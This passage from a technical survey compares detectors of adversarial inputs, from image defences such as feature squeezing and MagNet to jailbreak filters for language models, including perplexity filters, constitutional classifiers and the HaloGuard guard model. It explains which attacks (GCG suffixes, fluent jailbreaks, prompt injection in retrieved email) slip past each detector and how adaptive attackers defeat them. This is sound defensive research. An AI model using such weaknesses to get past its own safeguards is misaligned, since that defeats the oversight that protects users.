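
Here g(x) is the list of output probabilities. Suppose a classifier with two categories gives an image the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and its squeezed copy (0.3, 0.7). The score is |0.9 − 0.3| + |0.1 − 0.7| = 1.2. Scores range from 0 to 2, and a score of 2 means the classifier was completely confident in one category before squeezing and in another afterwards. When the detector uses several squeezers, it keeps the highest score.

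Xu, Evans and Qi set the threshold so that at most 5% of clean images in the calibration half of their data exceeded it. That gave 1.1402 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2128 on ImageNet, so the detector would flag a score of 1.2 on one dataset and pass it on the other. With the best combination of squeezers for each dataset, it caught 98% of successful attacks on handwritten digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. The rates varied widely between attacks:

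| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 21% | 43% |
| BIM (many small steps) | 55% | 64% |
| DeepFool (smallest change across a boundary) | 77% | 79% |
| JSMA (changes few pixels) | 84–89% | not tested |
| Carlini and Wagner's attacks | 98–100% | 92–100% |

Six of the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, and six of the nine on ImageNet, were versions of Carlini and Wagner's, so the averages would have been lower with a different mix. Feature squeezing also did worst against the single-step attack, which Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector caught most easily. The Mahalanobis detector flags inputs whose activations are far from those of clean images, while feature squeezing flags inputs whose prediction changes after a little blurring. None of the attackers in these tests knew about the squeezing.

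MagNet, Meng and Chen's defence, also compares an image with a processed copy, but it learns how to make the copy from clean images. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a shorter description and then tries to rebuild the original from it. An autoencoder trained only on clean images should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. Meng and Chen measure the reconstruction error

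E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖,

where ae(x) is the rebuilt image, and flag x if the error exceeds a threshold set on clean images. They run this check with two distances: L1, which adds up the changes to all the pixels, and L2, which gives more weight to large changes. The check reads only the image, so this part of MagNet is model-independent.

Reconstruction error can miss an attack that changes the image very little. MagNet therefore has another detector, which passes both the image and its reconstruction through the classifier and compares the probabilities. Its measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, then

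JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Mᵢ).

For the probabilities in the earlier example, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7), M is (0.6, 0.4) and the divergence, using natural logarithms, is about 0.21 out of a maximum of about 0.69. A very confident classifier may assign almost all the probability to the same category both times, which hides any difference. To avoid this, Meng and Chen divide the logits by a constant greater than 1 before computing the probabilities, which spreads the probability more evenly across the categories.

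MagNet handled more than 99% of the adversarial digits correctly for nine of ten attacks. This figure includes digits that MagNet missed but the classifier labelled correctly after they were rebuilt, so it is not a detection rate. Meng and Chen reported that performance fell sharply when the attacker knew MagNet's parameters.

A third approach keeps the image as it is and changes the model. Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*, train simple substitutes, such as logistic regression or a decision tree, to reproduce a neural network's predictions. They expect an attack designed for the network to affect a much simpler model differently, so the method works only when attacks transfer poorly between the two. They compare the models in three ways:

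- Prediction deviation flags an image if the two models choose different categories.
- Distance deviation adds up the differences between their probabilities, as feature squeezing does, and applies a threshold.
- Confidence drop flags an image if either model is too unsure of its own choice.

Prediction deviation has no threshold to adjust. Its false-positive rate is the share of clean images on which the substitute and the network disagree, so a substitute that matches the network on 90% of clean images raises false alarms on the other 10%. A useful substitute must be similar enough to the network to agree on clean images but different enough to disagree on attacks.

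This was feasible for small grey images of digits and clothing, where the substitutes could work from raw pixels or a simple summary of the image's edges. On CIFAR-10 the substitutes were too inaccurate with either, so Feldsar and colleagues gave them the network's activations instead, which makes the detector white-box. They report results comparable to feature squeezing and MagNet, and better in several cases. However, the CIFAR-10 results do not show that the method works from outside the model.

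### Odd pixels and odd text

A detector that doesn't use the model's outputs has to find something unusual in the input itself. Photographs have statistical regularities. For example, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and abrupt changes tend to follow the outlines of objects. A perturbation can disturb these regularities even if nobody would notice it by eye.

Early detectors measured such properties with hand-crafted statistics, and later ones trained a network to learn them. PixelDefend, which Feldsar and colleagues use as a point of comparison, is one of the later detectors. Its network predicts each pixel of an image from the pixels before it. PixelDefend multiplies the probabilities of all the pixels to get the probability of the whole image, then ranks it among those of the training images. If only 10 of 1,000 training images are less probable than a new image, a detector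 set to allow a 5% false-alarm rate would flag the new image.

The perplexity filter works in much the same way for text, with tokens in place of pixels. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, compute the perplexity of a prompt x with t tokens as

PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₍<i₎) ],

where p(xᵢ | x₍<i₎) is the probability that a language model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. This is the same as taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and dividing 1 by it. Suppose a request has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The geometric mean is 0.25, so the perplexity is 4. If an attacker adds three meaningless tokens with a probability of 0.001 each, the perplexity of the whole prompt rises to about 63.

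The added tokens here have a perplexity of 1,000 on their own, but the harmless half of the prompt lowers the perplexity of the whole. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) therefore also tests a windowed filter, which splits the prompt into stretches of ten tokens and flags the prompt if any stretch is too improbable. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a method that evaluates each token together with its neighbours.

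Both perplexity filters that Jain and colleagues tested caught nearly every attack made with GCG, which adds an optimised string to the request. At most 1% of these attacks got past the whole-prompt filter on any of five open models. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in AdvBench, so all of those requests passed by design. A perplexity filter detects unusual text, not harmful text, so the model itself still has to refuse harmful requests written in ordinary English.

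Alon and Kamfonas got similar results when they computed the probabilities with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Nearly 90% of their GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially short ones with code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which changing "This film is good" to "This film is goodd" raises its GPT-2 perplexity from 137 to 1,045.

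GCG prompts are long because they consist of a full request followed by a long suffix, whereas many innocent prompts with extreme perplexity scores are short. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on perplexity and length together, which did better than the best single threshold on perplexity. It caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set but missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had perplexity as low as regular text.

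*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same division in tests on Google's Gemini models, where attacks were hidden in material the model retrieves for a user, such as an email. Perplexity worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings and poorly against one that produces readable sentences.

Automatic attacks can also produce text that is no more unusual than the original. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), an automatic attack called BEAST raised the average perplexity of only 9 out of 21 prompts. The paper concludes that a perplexity filter is not practical on its own, because ordinary texts vary so much that any threshold would produce many errors. The poor results of Wang and colleagues' filter support this conclusion. Perplexity is a good test for one family of jailbreaks, which does not include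 those written in normal sentences.

False alarms are also a problem. The filters that Jain and colleagues tested flagged 6% of normal instructions from the AlpacaEval collection when scoring the whole text and 9% when scoring it in windows. The researchers consider it untenable to refuse that many users, but suggest that prompts with high scores could be sent to other defences.

### Guard models and written constitutions

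To catch a fluent jailbreak from the text alone, a detector has to work out what the user is requesting. Guard models are separate language models that do this. Developers usually train them on prompts that people or other models have sorted into a dozen or so categories of harm. How a guard model classifies a new prompt therefore depends on which prompts were collected and on the labelling policy of whoever compiled them.

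Researchers at the AI company Anthropic started from the policy instead. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, write a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language that describes both forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden side includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted side includes explaining high-school chemistry. They turn the rules into training data as follows:

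1. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover all the categories.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques.
4. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks invents new ones.
5. The developers add ordinary harmless prompts and answers, to keep false alarms down.

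If a new danger comes up, the developers can add a rule and generate new training data without waiting for real attacks to accumulate. The classifiers are supervised detectors, but most of the attacks they learn from are synthetic.

The system has one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and also learns to block prompts that would make the answer unintelligible to the output classifier, which does not see the prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the protected model writes it and estimates after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there.

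A later, lower score cannot restore a stopped answer, so the highest score so far determines the outcome. If three tokens score 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, a threshold of 0.8 stops the answer at the second token. Training on the highest score alone would match this use, but it can be unstable because only one token in each answer then affects the weights. Sharma and colleagues therefore start by training on each token's separate score and shift gradually to the running maximum during the first three-quarters of training.

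They evaluated two versions, and the best-known results come partly from one and partly from the other:

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers based on | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
| Subject of the constitution | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | People competing for rewards of up to $15,000 | An automated set of jailbreak attempts |
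| Outcome | Nobody found a universal jailbreak | The system blocked over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers |
| Refusals on traffic from Claude.ai | About 44% in total | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that draws detailed answers to the great majority of questions in a dangerous field. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one. They knew how the system was built and had ten questions to get answered. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, although nine contained answers to more than six.

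This is strong evidence that the design can withstand determined attackers, but the system that withstood them refused almost half of normal traffic. The later version is more practical to deploy. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and refused 19 more of the 5,000 sampled conversations. However, it was tested on automated attempts, which are easier to withstand than people who adapt to what they see, even though some of the jailbreaks were new to the classifiers. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader subject, the false-positive rate was about 1.7%, so the rate of wrongful refusals also depends on how much the constitution forbids.

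Another comparison used a sample of the competition's prompts. With the model's safety training as the only defence, 14% succeeded. The input classifier cut this to 2%, and both classifiers together cut it to 0.5%. There was little room for improvement, since only 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that is no longer entirely outside the model, because it adds probes.

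### HaloGuard and the limits of its benchmarks

Anthropic has not released its classifiers. HaloGuard, a guard model that Astroware AI published in July 2026, applies the same idea, and anyone can download it. It comes in two sizes, with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, and reads only the prompt. Its constitution has 46 parts, 29 on harmful subjects and 17 on ordinary ones, with 2,940 subcategories in all.

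*HaloGuard 1.0* focuses mainly on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. For each harmful subcategory, a language model writes pairs of prompts that share a topic and vocabulary but differ in intent. A prompt about committing arson and one about investigating it may both contain the words "accelerant" and "ignition point", so the guard cannot tell them apart by keywords. Harmless lookalikes make up 48% of the dataset's 1.26 million prompts, and harmful prompts make up 35%.

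On seven benchmarks of harmful and harmless prompts, the smaller version of HaloGuard averaged an F1 of 90.9 and the larger one 92.1. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct, and 100 is perfect. The best of the other open guards, the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard-Qwen, averaged 87.0. The smaller HaloGuard flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones.

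These are the developer's own results, and some conflict. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives the larger version's false-positive rate as 4.7% in one table, with 7.7% of harmful prompts missed, and as 3.5% in another, with 9.6% missed. The training data also imitated the style of prompts in benchmarks' training sets, which may have raised scores on the test sets. The lead almost disappears on PolyGuardPrompts, a multilingual benchmark released with the PolyGuard models, where the two HaloGuards scored 86.1 and 88.0 and PolyGuard-Qwen scored 87.1.

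Astroware AI also reviewed 1,420 of the guard's apparent errors and judged the benchmark's label wrong in about half of them. Most of the disputed cases were prompts labeled harmful that the guard let through, such as "Write a plan for world domination". Correcting the labels lowers the smaller version's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. But the reviewers judged each case by HaloGuard's own constitution, so the lower figure measures how well the guard follows the rules it learned from. An operator with stricter rules might agree with the benchmark's original labels.

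The largest errors appear outside English. In an early design, the developers translated only harmful prompts into other languages, and the guard learned to treat unfamiliar scripts as a sign of danger. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Translating harmless prompts as well reduced the problem, but the smaller version still flags 68.5% of safe prompts in Indian languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, and the larger version flags 60.7% and 52.6%. A service with many users in those regions could not block every prompt this guard flags.

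### What the detector has to see and understand

These designs all assume that an attack can be detected from the input or the outputs, but each relies on a different sign. The perplexity filter relies on the text being strange, and PixelDefend relies on the pixels being improbable. Feature squeezing relies on the prediction changing when the image loses some detail. A guard model relies on the attack having a harmful purpose that a reader could recognise.

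An output classifier makes this assumption easier to meet for language models. An attacker can disguise a prompt's purpose, but the attack succeeds only if the answer contains usable information. An image classifier outputs only a category and some probabilities, and "speed limit" is a normal answer unless other evidence suggests that the image shows a stop sign. The image detectors that use outputs therefore all need a second answer for comparison, either from an altered copy of the image or from a substitute model.

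Guard models also have to handle any input the protected model can handle. If a chatbot can follow a request in Yoruba and the guard cannot, the guard has no basis for classifying the request. Early in HaloGuard's development, its miss rate was much higher for translated requests than for English ones. An internal detector has less of this problem because it uses the results of the protected model's own processing.

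The obvious remedy is a guard as capable as the model it protects. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and found that the larger ones were consistently more robust, and that larger input classifiers had a smaller drop in performance on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Their prototype used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as both the guard and the protected model. In the later version, they moved the guard to a smaller model to reduce the cost, so it may fail to interpret some inputs that the protected model can.

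## Training on attacks or on clean data only

A detector can only pick up signs of an attack that appear in the data it receives, and its training data determines which of those signs it flags.

The argument for training on labelled attacks is that the detector learns exactly what to look for. It can pick up any difference between attacks and clean inputs, including ones nobody would have thought to measure. When a new attack appears, developers can add examples of it to the training data. They can also invent attacks in advance, as Anthropic did for its constitutional classifiers.

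The argument for clean data is that nobody has a complete list of attacks. A detector built from clean inputs does not depend on examples of any particular attack, so it may catch one that did not exist when it was built. Aldahdooh and colleagues reason that supervised detectors would be more efficient if there were only a few ways to attack a classifier. Since there are many, they recommend that researchers concentrate on unsupervised detectors.

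### The trade-off in one dimension

Suppose a detector measures one number x for each input. On clean inputs, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On inputs from a known attack, x is also normal with mean 0, but its standard deviation is 0.1. The operator accepts false alarms on 5% of clean inputs.

A detector trained only on clean data can flag only what is rare among clean inputs, so it flags values above 1.96 or below −1.96. The known attack almost never produces such values, so the detector misses nearly all of it.

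A supervised detector can compare how common each value is among attacks and among clean inputs:

p_attack(x) / p_clean(x) = 10 · exp(−49.5x²).

This ratio is highest at zero, so the detector flags the values closest to zero. The band from −0.063 to 0.063 contains 5% of clean inputs and about 47% of the attacks.

Now a new attack appears, with values that follow N(4, 1). The clean-data detector catches about 98% of the new attack inputs without changes. The supervised detector catches fewer than one in 50,000, because it still flags only values near zero.

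| Detector | Values flagged | False alarms | Known attack caught | New attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | Further than 1.96 from zero | 5% | Almost none | 98% |
| Trained on the known attack | Within 0.063 of zero | 5% | 47% | Almost none |
| Half the false alarms spent on each region | Within 0.031 of zero or further than 2.24 from it | 5% | 25% | 96% |

The last row shows what a designer could do after learning of both attacks. Covering the second region reduces detections of the known attack by almost half, because the false alarms must now be split between the two regions.

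By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no detector with the same false-positive rate can catch more of an attack than one that flags the inputs with the highest ratio of probability under the attack to probability under clean data. Supervised training tries to estimate that ratio. A detector trained only on clean data can estimate only the denominator, and ranking inputs by their rarity amounts to assuming that attacks are equally likely to produce any value. That is a reasonable guess about an unknown attack, but it fails when the attack produces values that are especially common in clean data.

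Carlini and Wagner tested Feinman and colleagues' density measure, which flags images with unusual activations, against an attack that took no account of the detector. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the altered images looked more typical than their originals by this measure. Feinman and colleagues had found the opposite in nearly every case, but with a different attack.

Feinman and colleagues' uncertainty measure detected 95% of the CIFAR-10 images that Carlini and Wagner made with the same attack. Neither this measure nor the one that failed needs attack examples to compute its score. Although a clean-data detector is not tied to a particular attack, its results depend on how it defines an unusual input.

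### Two ways to learn from labelled attacks

Grosse and colleagues add an "adversarial" category to the classifier itself. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, the procedure has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier with N categories.
2. Use it to make an adversarial version of every training image.
3. Label all of these images N + 1 and add them to the original training set.
4. Train a new classifier on the combined set.

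A classifier of handwritten digits would get an eleventh category, where it should put an altered 3. The usual way of making a classifier robust is instead to label the altered 3 as a 3 and train the model to get it right. Adding a category also means that the operator has to replace the protected model.

Gong and colleagues train a separate network to classify images as clean or adversarial, using the original images and their altered versions, and leave the protected model unchanged. Metzen and colleagues' detector is trained on the same kind of labels but takes the protected model's activations as input.

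Carlini and Wagner rebuilt both image-based detectors and found that they caught nearly all attacks of two simple kinds. After training on Carlini and Wagner's own, stronger attack, the detectors also did well on handwritten digits they had not seen before, where Grosse and colleagues' method caught 98.5% of the attacks and Gong and colleagues' caught 98%. Training on attacks that aimed for any wrong category was also enough to catch attacks that aimed for a specific one.

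The results were much worse on CIFAR-10, where a 70% detection rate came with a 40% false-positive rate, though neither group had claimed that its method worked on that dataset. Metzen and colleagues had claimed that their detector worked on CIFAR-10, and Carlini and Wagner confirmed that it was 99% accurate on simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train detected 81% of adversarial inputs with a 28% false-positive rate.

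Li and Li's detector, which looks for statistical patterns in each layer's activations, had a similar problem. Li and Li reported that its first classifier caught 80% of attacks with no false positives. When Carlini and Wagner trained and tested the detector on their stronger attack, the first classifier caught only 56% of attacks on CIFAR-10, with a false-positive rate of 40%.

None of the attackers in these tests knew about the detector. Li and Li's detector was trained on examples of the attack, so unfamiliarity cannot explain its failure. Training on labelled attacks helps only if attacks and clean inputs differ in something the detector measures and can learn to recognise.

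### Eight detectors on four datasets

Aldahdooh and colleagues compared three supervised detectors with five unsupervised ones on the same classifiers and attacks. The supervised ones are:

- KD+BU, Feinman and colleagues' combination of density and uncertainty.
- LID (local intrinsic dimensionality), which uses an input's distances to its nearest neighbours to describe the region of activation space around it.
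- NSS (natural scene statistics), which computes 18 statistics from the pixels and gives them to a classifier.

The five unsupervised detectors are feature squeezing, MagNet, NIC, DNR (deep neural rejection) and SFAD (selective and feature-based adversarial detection). DNR and SFAD train additional classifiers on the protected model's later layers and flag an image if those classifiers' confidence in its category is too low. SFAD also flags an image if its own prediction differs from the protected model's. Aldahdooh and two of his co-authors designed SFAD.

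The table shows the average detection rate over 17 to 19 attack settings per dataset, with the average false-positive rate in brackets. All these attacks use the classifier's gradients. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 categories.

| Detector | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supervised** | | | | |
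| KD+BU | 53% (2%) | 46% (4%) | 49% (9%) | 31% (2%) |
| LID | 76% (1%) | 67% (10%) | 59% (11%) | 46% (8%) |
| NSS | 77% (0%) | 48% (7%) | 54% (1%) | 45% (22%) |
| **Unsupervised** | | | | |
| Feature squeezing | 95% (5%) | 44% (5%) | 35% (5%) | 29% (5%) |
| MagNet, detection only | 79% (0.2%) | 10% (1%) | 40% (0.5%) | 1% (1%) |
| DNR | 67% (10%) | 27% (10%) | 34% (10%) | not tested |
| SFAD | 90% (11%) | 52% (11%) | 50% (11%) | 35% (16%) |
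| NIC | 99.8% (10%) | 79% (10%) | 86% (10%) | 100% (10%) |

The comparison gave two of the supervised detectors a large advantage. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained KD+BU and LID separately for each attack on 70% of the test images, then tested them on the same attack with the other 30%. NIC, which was trained without attacks, still did better. Its false-positive rates on CIFAR-10 and SVHN were about the same as LID's, so it is reasonably fair to compare the two detectors by the gaps of 12 and 27 percentage points.

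NIC and DNR both learned from clean data only, but at the same false-positive rate on CIFAR-10, NIC caught 79% of attacks and DNR caught 27%. Learning from clean data therefore does not by itself explain NIC's success. The differences within the unsupervised group are larger than any general difference between the two groups. NIC examines every layer of the protected model, while DNR examines only three, which may explain part of the gap.

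Detectors trained only on clean data had a clearer advantage against attacks that don't use the classifier's gradients. SFAD, one such detector, caught 93% of these attacks on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN, while the best supervised detectors caught 89% and 77%. The gap was largest on Tiny ImageNet, where NIC, also trained only on clean data, caught all of them, SFAD caught 74% and the best supervised detector caught 43%.

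### How far the lessons carry

Aldahdooh and colleagues trained NSS on a single attack, PGD (which changes an image in many small steps), so their results also show how well a supervised detector recognises attacks related to the one it was trained on. On SVHN, NSS caught 99.95% of PGD images when the attack could change each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels. Limiting the sum of the changes to all pixels instead removed the trace that NSS had learned, and NSS caught 0.5% of the images, no better than its false-positive rate.

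KD+BU and LID had trouble even when the type of attack stayed the same. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained a second, similar classifier, made adversarial images against it, and used them on the original. For PGD with a perturbation limit of 16 on CIFAR-10, LID's detection rate fell from 99% to 0.8%, and KD+BU's from nearly 100% to 0.3%. The researchers report the same false-positive rates for both tests, which suggests they did not retrain the detectors in between.

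Across nearly the same list of attacks on CIFAR-10, LID's average fell from 67% to 30% and KD+BU's from 46% to 26%. The averages of the four clean-data detectors in this test stayed level or rose. NIC was not among them because it takes too long to run.

Detectors trained only on clean data can also miss attacks. In *Nowhere to Hide*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) point out that MagNet catches 100% of images from a one-step attack at a strength of 32 but only 3% at 16. They therefore give an isolation forest two measures like MagNet's: the reconstruction error, to catch large alterations, and the change in the classifier's prediction, to catch small ones. The forest learns from clean images which combinations of the two are normal.

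### Testing against several attacks at once

A detector can do well on average across many attacks yet miss one of them every time, and an operator cannot choose which attack the detector will face. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter criterion. It attacks each image in several ways, discards the attempts that do not fool the classifier, and counts the image as detected only if the detector flags every remaining version. The attackers do not know about the detector.

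Suppose a detector catches 90% of the adversarial images from each of four attacks, and its misses are independent across attacks. It would catch all four versions of only 66% of images. With 13 attacks, the most that MEAD groups together on CIFAR-10, that share would fall to 25%. In practice the misses overlap, so the drop is usually smaller.

Many of the attacks differ only in their objective, the quantity that the attacker tries to maximise. To show why this matters, Granese and colleagues built a small example with two clusters of points. The usual objective moved points across the boundary into the other category, while an objective called Gini impurity left them near the boundary, where the classifier was least certain. They trained one detector on each kind of attack and a third on both:

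| Detector trained on | Accuracy with the usual objective | Accuracy with Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|
| The usual objective | 71% | 62% |
| Gini impurity | 63% | 87% |
| Both | 66% | 80% |

As in the one-dimensional example, training on both attacks gives better coverage but does not match a specialist on its own attack.

For the main tests, they trained three supervised detectors on PGD at a single strength. The table gives the results when a detector had to catch every version of an image:

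| Detector | Learned from | AUROC, MNIST | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | FPR at 95% TPR, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | Attacks | 0.907 | 0.718 | 66% |
| LID | Attacks | 0.854 | 0.640 | 82% |
| KD+BU | Attacks | 0.515 | 0.530 | 95% |
| Feature squeezing | Clean data | 0.728 | 0.664 | 74% |
| MagNet | Clean data | 0.934 | 0.646 | 70% |

Neither detectors trained on attacks nor those trained only on clean data are better overall. NSS did best on CIFAR-10 and MagNet did best on MNIST. But even NSS would have to flag two-thirds of clean CIFAR-10 images to catch 95% of attacks on that dataset.

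The performance of the clean-data detectors also depended on the attacker's objective. On CIFAR-10, against attacks that limited the sum of the pixel changes, feature squeezing had an average AUROC of 0.928 when the attacks used the usual objective and 0.735 when they used Gini impurity. LID did worse with the usual objective (0.696) than with Gini impurity (0.889). Granese and colleagues suggest that unsupervised detectors misclassify images near the classifier's boundary as natural.

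One response is to train several specialized detectors and combine them. In *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023) trained four small detectors, each on attacks with a different objective. Each detector used only the classifier's logits and was unreliable on its own. The one trained on attacks that used Gini impurity as their objective detected 0% of the examples from one attack with a different objective.

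The combined detector takes a weighted average of the four detectors' probabilities. For each input, it chooses the weights that minimise the largest distance between this average and any of the four probabilities. Suppose the detectors give probabilities of 0.95, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 that an image is adversarial. An ordinary average would be 0.325, because the three low probabilities outweigh the high one. This method gives 0.5, which is equally far from the highest and lowest probabilities.

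On CIFAR-10, the combination outperformed NSS in most groups of attacks. Against 13 attacks at once, it had an AUROC of 0.889, while NSS had 0.094. Against attacks of the same type and strength as those NSS was trained on, the combination had 0.823 and NSS had 0.830. Both were close to chance (0.534 and 0.564) against a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that makes very small changes, so combining supervised detectors helps them detect more attacks, but not all.

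### Clean-data detectors from 2025 and 2026

*Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) presents U-CAN, a system for image classifiers that tries to make clean data more informative. It attaches a small network to each of several layers in the protected model, whose own weights stay unchanged. The small networks learn from clean images to place images of the same category close together and to separate the categories. If clean images form tight clusters, even a small shift caused by an attack should stand out. An existing clean-data detector then looks for outliers among the representations these networks produce.

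Mizrahi and colleagues tested U-CAN on three datasets, three classifiers and four attacks at two strengths, and reported F1 scores. At the higher strength, adding U-CAN to DNR raised DNR's average F1 from 78.8 to 95.5 against PGD and from 78.7 to 86.0 against AutoAttack, a collection of attacks. Feature squeezing was slightly better against the one-step attack, scoring 85.8 to U-CAN's 84.6.

If half of the test images are adversarial, a detector that flags every image has an F1 of 66.7. Many of DNR's F1 scores without U-CAN are between 66 and 67, so it may have been doing little more than flagging everything. Detectors with the same higher F1 can also have very different false-positive rates. With the same split, a detector that catches 95% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 40% and one that catches 70% at 3% both have an F1 of 81.

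*Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025) adapts a method that factories use to find defective products. Several "student" networks learn to imitate the internal features of a pretrained "teacher", using clean images only. They should imitate it well on similar images and poorly on unfamiliar ones, so the disagreement between students and teacher serves as the score. The detector outperformed three others on two of four image datasets. On the other two, it did about as well as they did against large alterations. Small alterations generally produce low scores, and Rojas suggests relying on other defences for those.

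MTK, a detector for language models, outperformed competing detectors in most of its designers' 2026 tests. It does not learn from jailbreaks, but it does use labelled malicious prompts.

### Attack labels in unsupervised detectors

MTK's isolation forest trains only on benign prompts, but its input features depend on how benign reference prompts rank against malicious ones. Without the malicious references, every prompt would have the same features, and the detector could not tell them apart. MTK therefore needs labelled harmful requests, though not labelled jailbreaks.

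Labels can also enter through the choice or weighting of layers, as they do in one version of FrameShield and in Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector. U-CAN shows that there is an alternative. For every layer, Mizrahi and colleagues calculate

½(s⁺ − s⁻),

where s⁺ is the average similarity of clean images to the centre of their own category and s⁻ is their average similarity to the centres of other categories. A layer with values of 0.8 and 0.2 scores 0.3, and one with 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.1. They keep the later layers, starting from a point where the categories separate well enough, and need no attacks to find it.

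But they did use attacks to set the threshold. For each combination of detector, attack, classifier and dataset, they reported the highest F1 that any threshold gave. Every detector in the comparison had this advantage, so the ranking may still be fair. But the scores are higher than an operator should expect, because an operator has to set one threshold before knowing which attack will arrive. Setting the threshold on clean data, as Xu, Evans and Qi did for feature squeezing, avoids this problem.

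A small change to the training objective can also turn an unsupervised detector into a supervised one. Rojas describes a design by Park and Kang with a student and a teacher network, much like his own. Park and Kang add adversarial examples from a one-step attack to the training, so that the student's outputs differ from the teacher's on altered images. The detector still scores an image by how much the two networks' outputs differ, but the score now reflects a known attack.

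Unsupervised detectors are hard to build without any labelled attacks. Aldahdooh and colleagues list tuning as one of the two main difficulties of unsupervised detection, because settings that suit one model and dataset may not suit another. Without attacks to test on, a designer can measure each setting's false-positive rate but not its detection rate. Tuning on a few known attacks is a sensible compromise if the final test uses different ones. Otherwise the test only measures how well the detector works on the attacks used to tune it.

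### Why an unusual input need not be an attack

The second difficulty Aldahdooh and colleagues list is finding features of clean data that do not also change with noise or with processing such as compression. A photograph taken in poor light may differ from the training images more than an adversarial example does. In text, misspellings and code can raise a prompt's perplexity above that of an attack.

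If a new group of harmless users in the one-dimensional example produced values that follow N(1, 1) instead of N(0, 1), the clean-data detector would flag about 17% of their inputs, more than three times the rate it was set for. The supervised detector would flag about 3%, because it tests for a specific pattern and these users' inputs show less of it.

Carlini and Wagner found that a detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel relied on a feature that had little to do with attacks as such. The detector uses principal component analysis, which describes images by their patterns of variation, and looks for high values in the patterns that contribute least. It worked on the handwritten digits in MNIST because the pixels at the edge of those images are almost always exactly zero, and typical attacks change them slightly. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference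 between attacks and clean images. A detector that relies on empty borders could also flag a harmless scan with a few grey specks at the edge.

One direct remedy in supervised training is to include unusual but harmless inputs and label them clean. Aldahdooh and colleagues did this for KD+BU and LID by adding random noise to images, matched in size to the adversarial changes, so the detectors had to learn to distinguish attacks from noise of the same size. NSS was trained without such examples, and its false-positive rate on Tiny ImageNet was 22%. Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute this to the many noisy images in that dataset and suggest adding noisy images to NSS's clean training data.

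Labeled training data helps a detector only with the kinds of harmless input the data includes. HaloGuard's early design had no translated harmless prompts in its training data, so it flagged harmless Chinese prompts. A detector trained only on clean English data might have made the same mistake.

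## Detection when the attacker knows about the detector

Most of the detection rates so far come from tests in which the attacker did not know about the detector. Adaptive attackers, who know about the detector, have defeated published white-box and black-box detectors on images and text.

A secret detector makes the attacker's task harder, and one argument for reading internals is that outsiders cannot see them.

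### What a closed model hides

An outsider needs only a copy of a text classifier to test a draft attack against it. Testing the attack against a probe on a closed model requires both a copy of the probe and the activations it reads, which stay on the provider's servers.

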